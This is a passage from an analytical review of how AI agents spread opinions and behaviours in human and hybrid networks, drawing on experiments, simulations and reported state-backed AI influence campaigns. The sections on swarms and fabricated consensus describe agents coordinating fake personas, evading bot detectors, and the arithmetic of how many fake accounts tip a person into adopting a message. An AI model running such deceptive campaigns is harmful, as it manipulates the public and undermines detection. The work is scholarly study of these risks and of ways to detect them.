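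When all the players were people, they followed the tip about half the time and split almost evenly between the two roads. Agents running on GPT-5.4 mini followed it 3% of the time. In groups with no people, nearly all the agents therefore took the other road and spent 96 minutes on it, although any one of them could have saved more than an hour by switching.

The table compares the mixed groups with what would have happened if people and agents had kept these habits. The imbalance is the average distance from an even split, in percentage points, so 50 would mean everyone used the same road.

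| Agents among the 20 players | Expected imbalance | Observed imbalance | How often people followed the tip | Average trip, people | Average trip, agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 11 | 7 | 65% | 61.3 min | 61.2 min |
| 10 | 23 | 9 | 83% | 57.2 min | 66.5 min |
| 15 | 35 | 26 | 91% | 43.5 min | 80.2 min |

The more the agents avoided a road, the more people used it. With 15 agents, the five people brought the imbalance to within about two points of the lowest level that the agents' choices allowed. People didn't know how many agents they were playing with, and their guesses of the agents' share averaged between 63% and 69% whether the true share was 25% or 75%. They probably learned from their own trips, since they switched roads 73% of the time after a slow trip and 22% of the time after a fast one.

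The researchers didn't assign people to the three compositions in a fully random order, and they changed some of their procedures after seeing early results. But the imbalance was lower than expected in all 24 groups, so people almost certainly adjusted. This counts against premise 4, at least in a game where people gain by doing the opposite of what the agents do. But when people adopt a technology or an opinion, they usually gain by agreeing with others.

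### Agreeing on what a shape looks like

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a game that rewards agreement. Over 40 rounds, 24 players described the same ambiguous figure, made of flat geometric pieces. In each round, they formed new random pairs and each wrote one English sentence about the figure. Players then saw their partner's sentence and earned more the closer an automatic measure rated the two in meaning. They knew that some partners might be AI agents but not how many. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model that can interpret images.

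The table shows the average similarity of the final descriptions across all possible pairs of players. The last column shows the share of those pairs made up of a person and an agent.

| Share of agents | People | Agents | Similarity of final descriptions | Pairs of a person and an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 | 0% |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.751 | 23% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 | 46% |
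| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.594 | 52% |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 | 39% |

Agreement rises, falls and rises again as the share of agents grows, a pattern that a weighted average of people and agents could not produce. Chen and colleagues distinguish three regimes. When there are only a few agents, they adapt to the people and help them agree. When agents make up a third or a half of the group, neither side fully adapts to the other. At 75%, the group agrees again, but now the people adopt the agents' way of describing the figure. The group with three agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the one with 18 agents settled on "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". The average score for how strongly a description compares the figure to something real, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.80 to 0.05.

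Part of the dip in agreement is arithmetic. Suppose people and agents formed two camps that never influenced each other, with a similarity of 0.75 inside each camp and 0.45 between them. The group average would be 0.68 with three agents, 0.61 with eight, 0.59 with 12 and 0.63 with 18. It would fall in the middle because pairs with one member from each camp are most common there. This arithmetic can't explain why three agents raised agreement above the level for people alone, or why agreement recovered so fully with 18.

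Comparing how far people and agents moved towards each other's original descriptions gives better evidence of influence. In the group with eight agents, people met other people in about two thirds of their rounds, and agents met people in slightly more than two thirds of theirs. Yet people moved further towards the agents' descriptions than agents moved towards the people's.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to two differences between the agents and people. Before the game began, the agents' descriptions were much more alike than people's, presumably because the agents came from the same model, so someone who met several agents heard nearly the same thing each time. In the early rounds, the agents also changed their descriptions less than people, who were still adapting to their partners. The agents acted somewhat like a committed minority, although nobody had told them to keep their descriptions.

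The paper reports that eight agents "contribute 60.7% of the final words", but this overstates their role. The measure adjusts for the number of agents and people, so 50% means that an average agent and an average person contributed equally. At 60.7%, each agent was roughly one and a half times as likely as each person to be an early user of a word that lasted. For the ideas behind the words, the score was about 36% with eight agents and 100% with 18. The 36% means that the average agent contributed less than the average person.

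Chen and colleagues also changed the agents' instructions in new groups with eight agents. When they told agents to keep their own wording, agreement fell by a further 9.6%, but the ratio of the agents' influence on ideas to their influence on words more than doubled. When they told agents to imitate their partners, agreement hardly changed and that ratio fell by 43%.

Replacing the model with a smaller one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, raised agreement from 0.534 to 0.725. The researchers explain that the smaller model couldn't keep its descriptions consistent from round to round, so it had no steady influence on people, who converged among themselves. But the group average includes the agents' sentences, so the weaker agents probably also ended up close to the people's wording. That would fit the music experiment, in which less capable models tended to follow others more.

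### Does people's resistance give way?

After the game, each person reviewed nine of their rounds, guessed whether the partner had been an AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to adopt the partner's sentence. Willingness was 0.46 points lower when they believed the partner was an AI, after adjusting for how close the sentence was to their own and to the group's average. It was higher for sentences close to the group's average. In the group with 18 agents, people were more willing to adopt sentences from partners they believed were AIs than from those they believed were people. Yet they were less happy with the final description than people in the group with three agents. Chen and colleagues conclude that pressure to conform overcame their resistance.

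This is plausible, but that group had only six people. People may also have guessed that a partner was an AI because they disliked the sentence. A better test is to tell randomly chosen participants that they are playing with bots. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* did this, and people still herded. *Field Experiments of Social Influence and Contagion with AI-Assisted Bots* (Oda, Tsvetkova and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for ordinary online communities, in which human accounts and clearly labelled bots make similar contributions on Reddit, Wikipedia and a charity site. This design would be useful for premise 2 because it measures effects on onlookers as well as on the recipients of the comments, awards or donations.

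Chen and colleagues' study ended with the game, so we don't know whether people would have kept describing shapes the agents' way with each other. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) discusses a proposed effect of this kind, called norm leakage, in which people carry habits from their conversations with AI into their interactions with other people.

### Why one run decides little

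The experiment's main weakness is that it had only one group of each composition. The statistical tests treat the players in a group as independent evidence, although they had been influencing one another for 40 rounds. A very small *p*-value is therefore weak evidence of what another group of 16 people and eight agents would do. Groups that start out identical can end up different, as Music Lab's eight worlds did when they produced different hits. The agents' early similarity is likely to recur in new groups, since it comes from the model, but the percentages at which one regime gives way to another could easily differ.

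*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* has the same problem but a different result. Its networks were grids of 25 positions, and a new participant filled each position in each of eight rounds. Participants read their neighbours' statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease, picked the one they thought the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it. The researchers scored each statement as −1, 0 or 1 and measured polarization by the variance of the scores, which starts at about 0.99 if 14 statements are on one side and 11 on the other.

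The network that was half people and half agents ended at 0.20, lower than both the network of people (0.45) and the average for networks of agents running on Grok-4-Fast (0.36). The midpoint of those two figures is about 0.40. Perhaps agents wrote statements that bridged the two sides, as the paper suggests.

But the researchers ran the mixed network and the human one only once each. They ran the network of agents 21 times, and the 95% confidence interval for its average was 0.22 to 0.49, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 across runs. If the other kinds of network vary as much, two runs of the same kind would often differ by more than the 0.25 that separated the mixed network from the human one. The researchers call these results preliminary.

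Even if the result held up, it wouldn't contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that agreement fell when half the members were agents. Two people can agree in different words that red meat is harmful, which would count as agreement in one experiment but not in the other. The participants on the grid also had no earlier statement to defend, and the instructions asked them to find common ground. When the researchers asked the agents for their own opinions instead, networks of agents ended at 0.57.

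### Bots that help a group

Agents that behave differently from people can be useful. In an experiment published in 2017, Shirado and Christakis had people in a network play a colour coordination game. Adding a few bots that sometimes chose at random greatly improved the groups' performance, according to *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021).

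A small example shows how randomness can help. Four players stand in a line, and each has to choose red or blue so that no neighbours match. They currently have red, blue, blue, red. The middle two clash, but if either switches, that player will clash with their other neighbour instead. No single switch reduces the number of clashes, so sensible players are stuck. If the last player is a bot that switches to blue at random, the third player then clashes with both neighbours and changes to red, which solves the puzzle. Jones and colleagues found that the benefit depends on where in its decision an agent uses randomness and on the population it is in.

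Bots can also help by changing who is connected to whom. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) studied 1,024 people in 64 networks playing a game in which cooperation benefits the group but costs the individual. Cooperation usually declines in such games, but it rose from 60.4% to 79.4% when bots using only local information intervened in people's choice of partners.

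More bots aren't always better, at least in theory. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, analysed a mathematical model in which cooperators pay a cost *c* to give each contact a benefit *b*, and people tend to copy contacts who are doing well. Bots in random positions reward cooperators and give defectors nothing. If everyone has *k* contacts, cooperators outnumber defectors in the long run once the share of bots exceeds

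((*c*/*b*)*k* − 1) / (*k* − 1).

With four contacts, a cost of 0.4 and a benefit of 1.4, this is about 5%. For the case Fu and colleagues simulate, their equations give 42% cooperation without bots and about 78% when bots hold 40% of the positions. Cooperation peaks near that share of bots and then declines, because the bots separate people from one another and cooperation can no longer spread between them. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) similarly predicts that a group's performance will rise and then fall as its share of AI members grows, though it describes many of its claims as conjectures.

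Fu and colleagues used a model with no human participants and assumed that payoffs only slightly affect whom people copy. Their most surprising result is that cooperators come to outnumber defectors once bots that do nothing hold more than about 17% of the positions in the network. These bots neither reward nor punish anyone, and nobody copies them, but they take up places in the network, which leaves cooperators with fewer defectors around them. Agents can therefore change a group's behaviour by joining it, even if they persuade nobody.

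## Fabricated consensus and automated influence campaigns

The bots in Fu and colleagues' model changed a group just by occupying places in its network. An operator can also fill such places with accounts that all seem to agree. Fabricated consensus is the appearance of many independent supporters when one operator controls them all. Even if the accounts aren't persuasive, it works on people who wait for several contacts to adopt something before they do, because they assume that those contacts made up their own minds.

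### Three accounts, one source

Suppose Nadia follows 20 accounts and will repeat a slogan once 25% of them have. So far three have, or 15%. An operator gets her to follow two artificial accounts that use the slogan. Now 5 of the 22 accounts she follows have used it, or 22.7%, which is still below 25% because the new accounts also increase the total. A third artificial account raises the share to 6 of 23, or 26.1%, and Nadia repeats the slogan.

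In general, if *a* of a person's *k* contacts have adopted and the threshold is a share *θ*, the operator needs at least

(*θk* − *a*) / (1 − *θ*)

new accounts. For Nadia this is 2.7, so three. If none of her contacts had adopted, it would take seven. Fabricating support is therefore cheapest for ideas that already have some. If Nadia's threshold were a count of five contacts instead of a share, two accounts would do.

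If Nadia knew that one operator ran all three accounts, she could count them as a single source. She would then have 4 adopters among 21 sources, or 19%, and wouldn't adopt. The earlier formula for agents with correlated errors gives the same count, since at a correlation of 1 any number of accounts provide only as much information as one.

Removing fake accounts doesn't always solve the problem. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) describe "cyborg" propaganda, in which real people post versions of a centrally produced, AI-written message under their own names. Every account is genuine, but the messages all come from one source. Anyone who counts them as independent makes the same mistake Omar made in the office, although nobody there was trying to deceive him.

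Centola and colleagues' naming game is a laboratory version of fabricated consensus, because the researchers controlled all the confederates who pushed the new name. The game paired players with confederates automatically, but someone running an online influence campaign first has to get people to pay attention to their accounts.

### The swarm argument

Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* in January 2026 that a swarm of AI agents would hold conversations, learn from the responses and give each account its own personality, whereas older botnets acted "like megaphones, repeating one script".

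They describe five capabilities. One operator could run thousands of personas and update them all at once. The agents could map a social network, find receptive communities and adapt to each one's beliefs and slang. Their varied writing and posting times would help them evade detectors that look for similar accounts. They could test many versions of a message and spread the most successful ones at machine speed. Finally, they could stay active in a community for months or years, which human campaigners would find exhausting.

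The first harm Schroeder and colleagues expect is "synthetic consensus". People update their opinions partly on what they think their peers believe, so a swarm that posts matching stories in many communities could create the illusion of a majority within days. A swarm could also mislead people who only want to be right. A crowd's average judgement can beat an expert's, but only if its members judge independently, and a swarm would make a crowd look much more independent than it is. The fake discussion could also end up in the training data of later AI models, which might then repeat it after the campaign is over, a form of lock-in.

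Exposing a swarm might not undo the damage. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure because it makes people doubt everyone else online, and that genuine users will be falsely accused of being bots.

The article is a policy brief, and its support for the five premises is uneven. It covers in detail how agents could reach people and avoid detection. Its only support for the idea that influence would then spread further is a statement that the effect of bots could cascade to two or three degrees of separation, as research on people often finds. Nicholas Christakis, one of its authors, co-led the Honduran trial that found such effects, but only after nearly two years of home visits. The argument about independence is stronger because it doesn't need a cascade. A swarm that reaches people directly can mislead them about how many others agree.

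### Simulated campaigns

Researchers have used simulations to study the effects of swarms, because releasing one on the public would be hard to justify. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, put 50 agents on a simulated version of X. Ten were operators, told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at first. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. The researchers compared operators who knew only the goal, operators who also knew who their teammates were, and operators who also agreed on a strategy every five rounds.

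Each operator had 9 teammates among the 49 other accounts. Teammates received 82% of the operators' re-shares when the operators didn't know who their teammates were, 96% when they did, and 94% when they also planned together. Orlando and colleagues emphasise that knowing one's teammates worked nearly as well as joint planning. But most of the coordination occurred even when the operators didn't know their teammates, presumably because ten copies of one model with the same goal select the same posts. According to the paper's appendix, the prompt that named the teammates also explicitly told the operators to coordinate, so it is unclear how much effect the names alone had.

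The hashtag is a good way to track the campaign's spread because ordinary agents could only have picked it up from an operator, directly or through others. More than 80% of the sympathetic agents had used it by the time they had seen ten of the operators' posts, while opponents needed to see many more. The researchers point out that using a hashtag doesn't mean endorsing the campaign.

The operators' posts didn't travel far. Each led to a cascade of about four posts on average, including the original, and the average depth was 0.5 to 0.6 steps, so at least 40% of the operators' posts got no re-share or comment from anyone. A rough subtraction suggests that more than half of all responses came from other operators. In the university's announcement, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, says such campaigns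 are "already technically possible". The simulation supports this for coordination, and Ballon reports that a later run with 500 agents gave consistent results. The simulation is much weaker evidence that the campaigns would spread.

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger simulation, with 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 operators, whom a hidden manager guided through ten phases from reconnaissance to evaluation. Each of the 13 runs with operators had a matching run without them for comparison. On a scale from 0 to 10, the campaigns raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34. About half the civilians interacted with an operator's account or content. Civilians rarely relayed the campaign's material, so the operators probably caused most of the opinion change directly.

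A civilian's opinion in this simulation is a number that a formula updates. After each exposure, a language model rates how persuasive the post is and which side it takes. The program multiplies the rating by the civilian's trust in the source, a discount for repetition and several other weights. With a persuasiveness of 0.5, a trust of 0.4, a confidence of 0.8 and remaining weights that multiply to 0.1, one post moves the civilian's opinion by 0.016 points. A campaign that shows civilians enough of these posts is therefore almost certain to shift their opinions, and doubling one weight would roughly double the effect. Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

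A simulated audience can show that a plan is feasible, for example that agents can keep up their personas, divide the work and reach half the population under given rules for what appears in a feed. It can also compare two campaigns, or two defences, under the same assumptions. But it can't show how many real people would change their minds, because the researchers, or the model that simulates the audience, determined how the audience responds. The ratio of operators to civilians also matters, since one operator for every ten civilians would mean a million operator accounts in an online population of ten million.

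### Campaigns that people have reported

The New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, September 2026) describes several real campaigns. It reports that groups in Iran, China and Israel built agents from Chinese AI models that anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. US officials said these were among the first campaigns in which such agents handled every stage. The officials and the security researchers who tracked the campaigns also described them as crude.

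According to a reprint of the story, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), investigators found that the Iranian and Chinese campaigns had state backing and traced the two Israeli ones to private companies. Nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian accounts, which posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and spread memes and views hostile to the Republican Party.

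One of the Israeli companies was IntelEye, whose founders had worked for the spyware firm NSO Group. A US official said that its agents had created thousands of accounts and commented on the coming Israeli election. IntelEye denies that it runs influence campaigns and says it was testing how people could misuse AI models. According to its account in The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), the company bought 10,000 accounts, but only about 1,000 worked, and its agents were not very successful at boosting engagement. Some of the accounts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him, which fits a test or an attempt to stir up arguments better than an attempt to fabricate a consensus.

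These figures describe effort and reach. People can follow an account without believing or repeating what it posts, and some of the 80,000 followers may themselves have been fake. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported on earlier signs of such work in leaked documents, which suggested that a Chinese company, GoLaxy, was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

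In October 2026, a month after the Times story, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote that there was "currently no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. This seems to contradict the Times, but the paper sets a high bar for a swarm. It distinguishes four levels of automation:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary their messages.
2. Many artificial personas post coordinated content, mostly under human direction.
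3. Agents respond to engagement by changing their messages or targets, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and reassign tasks among themselves.

The agents in the Times story needed little human help, which goes beyond the second level. But the reports don't describe them adapting to how people reacted, which the third level requires, or revising their own goals. Hundreds of agents running crude campaigns also fall short of "at scale". The two accounts are therefore compatible, though they differ in emphasis. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect people and AI to run campaigns together before agents run them alone, while the Times describes agents already doing most of the work. The Times relies largely on anonymous officials, so outsiders can't easily determine how autonomous the agents were.

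Follower counts may also miss some of a campaign's reach. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues studied the risks in Mali and Ethiopia. Only an estimated 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, but they include many of the journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders whom others listen to. A false claim could pass from a social network to a radio talk show and then into conversation. People who hear it offline can't see the suspicious account it came from, and a correction posted online may never reach them. Premise 2 could plausibly hold this way, but the paper presents it as a risk and doesn't measure it.

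### The sceptics' case

The best-known study of an online influence campaign, by Gregory Eady and colleagues in 2023, found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. It examined the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that employed people to run fake accounts and tried to influence American voters on Twitter in 2016. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge this result and note that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content. On those figures, the average user in that 1% saw about 230 times as much of it as the average user outside.

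Schroeder and colleagues reply that human labour, blunt messages and slow improvement limited the campaign, and that language models remove these limits. This is only partly convincing, because although models do reduce the work of writing, the concentrated audience was a distribution problem, and better posts don't help much if the same few people see them. A swarm would have to win an audience in communities that the Russian accounts never reached. The null result can't rule out small effects, though, and comparing people who saw a lot of the content with people who saw little would miss any influence that the first group passed on to the second.

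In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), DiResta accepts that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but considers their effect on public opinion an open question. She describes how Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and how a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to produce articles in bulk. The evidence that AI helps with production is fairly strong. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI, with no detectable loss of credibility in a survey experiment.

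Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that we should see AI persuasion having effects in the real world, because in studies AI models now persuade people better than experts do, and every political campaign and intelligence agency can use them. Tadepalli finds no evidence of such effects. That should lower our estimate of how much automated influence campaigns achieve at present, although an effect of about one percentage point would be very hard to detect in an election result.

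*Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) introduces a Clemson University study of a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. The study followed the campaign's fabricated stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, through social media and into Google searches. In this view, Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about rather than what they believe. Repeating a story or searching for it would then count as adoption, and a campaign could succeed even if surveys found no change in beliefs.

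### What an AI can do in conversation

The evidence for premise 1 is strongest for conversations that people have agreed to have. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations, mostly about British policy questions. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed their ratings, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

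| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

Of the people who first opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to a charity.

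The AI's advantage came from how much information it could deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to a similar length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. Comments on social media are usually short, so agents there would probably lose this advantage. They might still argue as well as a coached champion, and an operator can run thousands of them. But the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had agreed to a conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes, while someone scrolling through a feed can ignore a stranger's reply.

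*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* tested something closer to a hidden campaign, in which a chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against its users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The effect did not clearly grow over time. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly had about ten times the effect.

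People who rarely mention basic income would have heard few of the chatbot's arguments, so the result doesn't show that concealment itself weakens an argument. But a real covert campaign would also struggle to get its arguments heard by people who rarely raise the topic. Both studies also tested a single speaker, so they measured how well an AI argues. Fabricated consensus depends on how many speakers people think they hear, so it could still persuade people even if covert arguments have little effect.

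### Can small effects still cascade?

A campaign that persuades few people directly may add few adopters overall, even if those people pass the idea on. Suppose it reaches a tenth of a population and converts one in a hundred of the people it reaches, or 0.1% of the population. If each adopter causes 0.64 further adoptions, the rough figure for the phone coupons, the total comes to 0.28%. Even with 0.9 further adoptions each, the total is only 1%. An idea that spreads much more easily than that would probably have taken off from a few enthusiastic people anyway, and the campaign would mainly have made it spread sooner.

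Complex contagions are different because they can have a tipping point. In the earlier four-contact network, increasing the seeds from 5% to 6% of members raises final adoption only from about 7% to 9%, but increasing them from 11% to 12% converts everyone. One more percentage point of supporters can therefore be decisive, but only in a group already close to tipping. Nobody knows how to identify such groups in the real world in advance, but an operator who can test messages continuously in many communities might find some by trial and error. This makes continuous testing the most worrying of the five capabilities for premise 3.

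The number of new supporters that an average shift in opinion produces also depends on where the threshold for support lies. If opinions follow a bell curve, shifting everyone by 0.034 standard deviations moves about 1.4% of people across the midpoint. If people speak up only when their views are at least two standard deviations above the original average, about 0.2% cross that threshold, and the contacts of everyone else see no difference.

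Fabricated consensus avoids this problem because the artificial accounts count as adopters from the start. The operator instead needs them to make up a large enough share of people's contacts. The 1,000 working accounts that IntelEye described would be 0.01% of a platform with ten million users, far too few to tip it. If they joined a community of 8,000 people, they would be 11% of all members, close to the tipping point in the four-contact network. A campaign of that size is therefore much more dangerous to a local forum or a professional group than to a national electorate, provided that the members accept the accounts as contacts.

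## Telling spread apart from coincidence and coordination

An outsider who reads the architects' channel sees three recommendations of one transcription service in three days. They might ask whether the idea spread from agent to agent, whether an AI or a person started it, and how many independent judgements the three posts represent. Premise 5 depends on how well observers can answer these questions from posts and links, without seeing prompts or logs.

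### Did anything spread?

Suppose half the members of a network are enthusiasts, who post about new software in 20% of weeks, and half are sceptics, who do so in 2%. Everyone follows two members, each of whom has an 80% chance of being the same type as the follower, and nobody influences anybody. Members will still post in 10% of the weeks that follow a week when neither contact posted, 15% when one did, and 18% when both did. An observer who can't see the types would easily mistake this rise for a response to the contacts' posts.

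Shalizi and Thomas explain why collecting more posts doesn't help distinguish influence from similarity. Because similar members form ties, what a member's contact did last week is a clue to the traits of both the contact and the member. It can therefore help predict what the member does this week, even if the contact had no influence. To rule out this possibility, an observer has to record either the traits that drive the behaviour or the traits that drive the ties.

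A popular test for influence uses one-way ties, but it can suggest influence where there is none. If Ian follows Joey but Joey doesn't follow Ian, the test assumes that influence would make Joey's past behaviour predict Ian's better than the reverse. Shalizi and Thomas found this asymmetry in a simulated network without any influence. It can appear when the members whom others follow differ systematically from their followers. This matters for Moltbook, where the test would be tempting because almost no ties are mutual.

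Matching is a more careful approach. *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) used it to study how a mobile service called Yahoo! Go spread among 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger. Users with an adopting friend seemed nine times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen users. The researchers then compared each of these users with someone who had no adopting friend but, judging by 46 characteristics, had been equally likely to have one. The figure fell to about three. Over the whole period, influence could explain at most half of the adoptions by people with adopting friends.

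The comparison with random users also made each additional adopting friend seem to matter more than the last, as in a complex contagion. Matching removed this pattern, because people with several adopting friends had been more like those friends. The figure of three is still an upper limit, since matching can't adjust for traits that nobody recorded. *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks* (Easley, Patacchini and colleagues, 2020) matched people on preferences inferred from their earlier choices, which reduced the estimated influence more than matching on observable characteristics did.

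Randomising exposure avoids the problem because who is exposed then doesn't depend on people's traits, as friendship does. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, used an experiment in which Facebook randomly hid some friends' links from people who would otherwise have seen them. People shared 0.130% of the links they saw and 0.019% of the links Facebook hid from them, so exposure made sharing 6.8 times as likely. Without randomisation, the estimate was 28.5 times, and adjusting for age and gender reduced it only to about 22.

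Adjusting for thousands of past behaviours, including how often each person had shared links from the same website, gave 7.4, statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's result. Observational estimates can therefore be close to the truth when the records are rich enough. But Eckles and Bakshy warn that this may not work for rare or new behaviours, and a claim that an AI agent has just invented has no history. Outside observers also rarely have such records and can't hide posts from randomly chosen users as a platform can.

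### When agents share a model

When agents that run on the same model read the same news and write the same thing, their posts and links may not show that the shared model and news are the cause. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* suggests that what agents posted on Moltbook mostly reflected their underlying model or initial prompt, not their contacts.

*Estimating peer effects in noisy, low-rank networks via network smoothing* (2026) develops a statistical approach that infers hidden similarities from the pattern of ties. It should help when similar members seek each other out, but it would probably miss similarities due to a shared model on Moltbook, where agents mostly found one another through a feed.

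Agents from different companies aren't necessarily independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) provides only weak evidence of shared blind spots, even though it reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and because the outcome is the same for every model, errors can be correlated even when forecasts are unrelated. If half the events happened, two programs that independently chose probabilities uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would have an error correlation of 0.75.

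Agents allow one test that is impossible with people. An observer who can guess the model can give fresh copies of it the same news, without any other agent's posts, and count how many write the same thing. If 30% of the fresh copies recommend the transcription service, influence is needed to explain only the share above 30%. The test's main weakness is that the observer also has to guess the prompt.

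### Inferring the type of contagion

When something has spread, the observer may also want to know whether one source was enough for a member to adopt it, because that determines which defences would work. *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks* (2023) describes how to infer this from the order in which members adopt. Well-connected members tend to adopt early in a simple contagion, where one source is enough, because they have many chances of exposure, but they tend to adopt late if members adopt only after a certain share of their contacts have.

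Andres, Ódor and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view*, tried to classify each adoption as one of three types from the behaviour of the adopter and their contacts. The useful clues were mostly about timing. Someone with a threshold adopts as soon as enough of their contacts have adopted, while someone open to simple contagion will probably adopt soon after one contact does. In simulations, the method classified 87% of adoptions correctly when the researchers knew how persuasive each exposure was and everyone's threshold. Without that knowledge, it classified 69% correctly, compared with 33% for random guessing.

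The third type is spontaneous adoption, in which contacts play no part. The researchers applied their two methods to 6,274 real adoptions of a hashtag for the French yellow vest protests. One method classified 6% of them as spontaneous and the other 79%. The methods probably disagreed because people don't post the moment they are convinced, and more of their contacts may post while they wait. After training on simulations that included such delays, the researchers classified most of the adoptions as simple contagion and few as spontaneous, but nobody knows the true answer for these data. AI agents that run only every few hours would cause the same difficulty, although an observer who knew their schedule could allow for it.

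The overall growth curve is easier to observe. In *Competition between simple and complex contagion on temporal networks* (Andres, Pastor-Satorras and colleagues, 2025), simulated members met new random contacts at every step and adopted through either type of contagion. Simple contagion at first grows exponentially. For a complex contagion that needs two adopting contacts, the early growth of the share of adopters, *ρ*, follows

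1/*ρ*(*t*) = 1/*ρ*(0) − *Ct*,

where *C* depends on how many contacts members meet and how often. If 1% of members start as adopters and *C* is 10, the value of 1/*ρ* falls from 100 to 90, 80 and so on. The share reaches 2% after five steps, 10% after nine, and then takes off.

A plot of 1/*ρ* that stays straight for a long time therefore points to complex contagion, but the difference from exponential growth appears late. If a curve of each kind rises from 1% to 2% in five steps, the two never differ by more than 0.1 percentage points along the way, which is one person in a network of 1,000. The researchers also averaged 100 simulations for each setting, whereas an observer sees only one spread. They call the work exploratory and not necessarily ready for real systems.

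### Did it start with an AI?

The earliest visible post is a poor guide to where an idea began. Marta's agent had read a review on another site, and a person could have told it what to write. *The Moltbook Illusion* compared two supposed signs of human prompting on Moltbook, irregular posting times and promotional or task-like wording, and found no association between them. The paper concludes that the two signs capture different kinds of human involvement. This is possible, but if both were good measures of human prompting, they should agree at least somewhat.

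The writing itself can help identify AI-generated posts. For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) had the open model Qwen2.5-72B imitate 100 real channels on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers. Given an imitation and a real post, a program that compared short sequences of letters correctly told which was which 96% of the time. Part of this success came from differences in period and subject, since the same method scored 66% on real posts from earlier months. The program also learned from labelled examples of the model's writing, which an observer facing an unknown campaign wouldn't have.

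Judging whole accounts is no easier. La Gatta et al. (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, asked language models to identify bots in three older collections of accounts. The models found 46% to 62% of the bots, and 26% to 42% of the accounts they flagged were genuine. A specialised detector did better, but the collections predate bots that run on language models. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) adds that standard tests inflate detectors' scores by comparing bots with random users, and recommends comparing bots with genuine people who post as often.

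### Were the sources independent?

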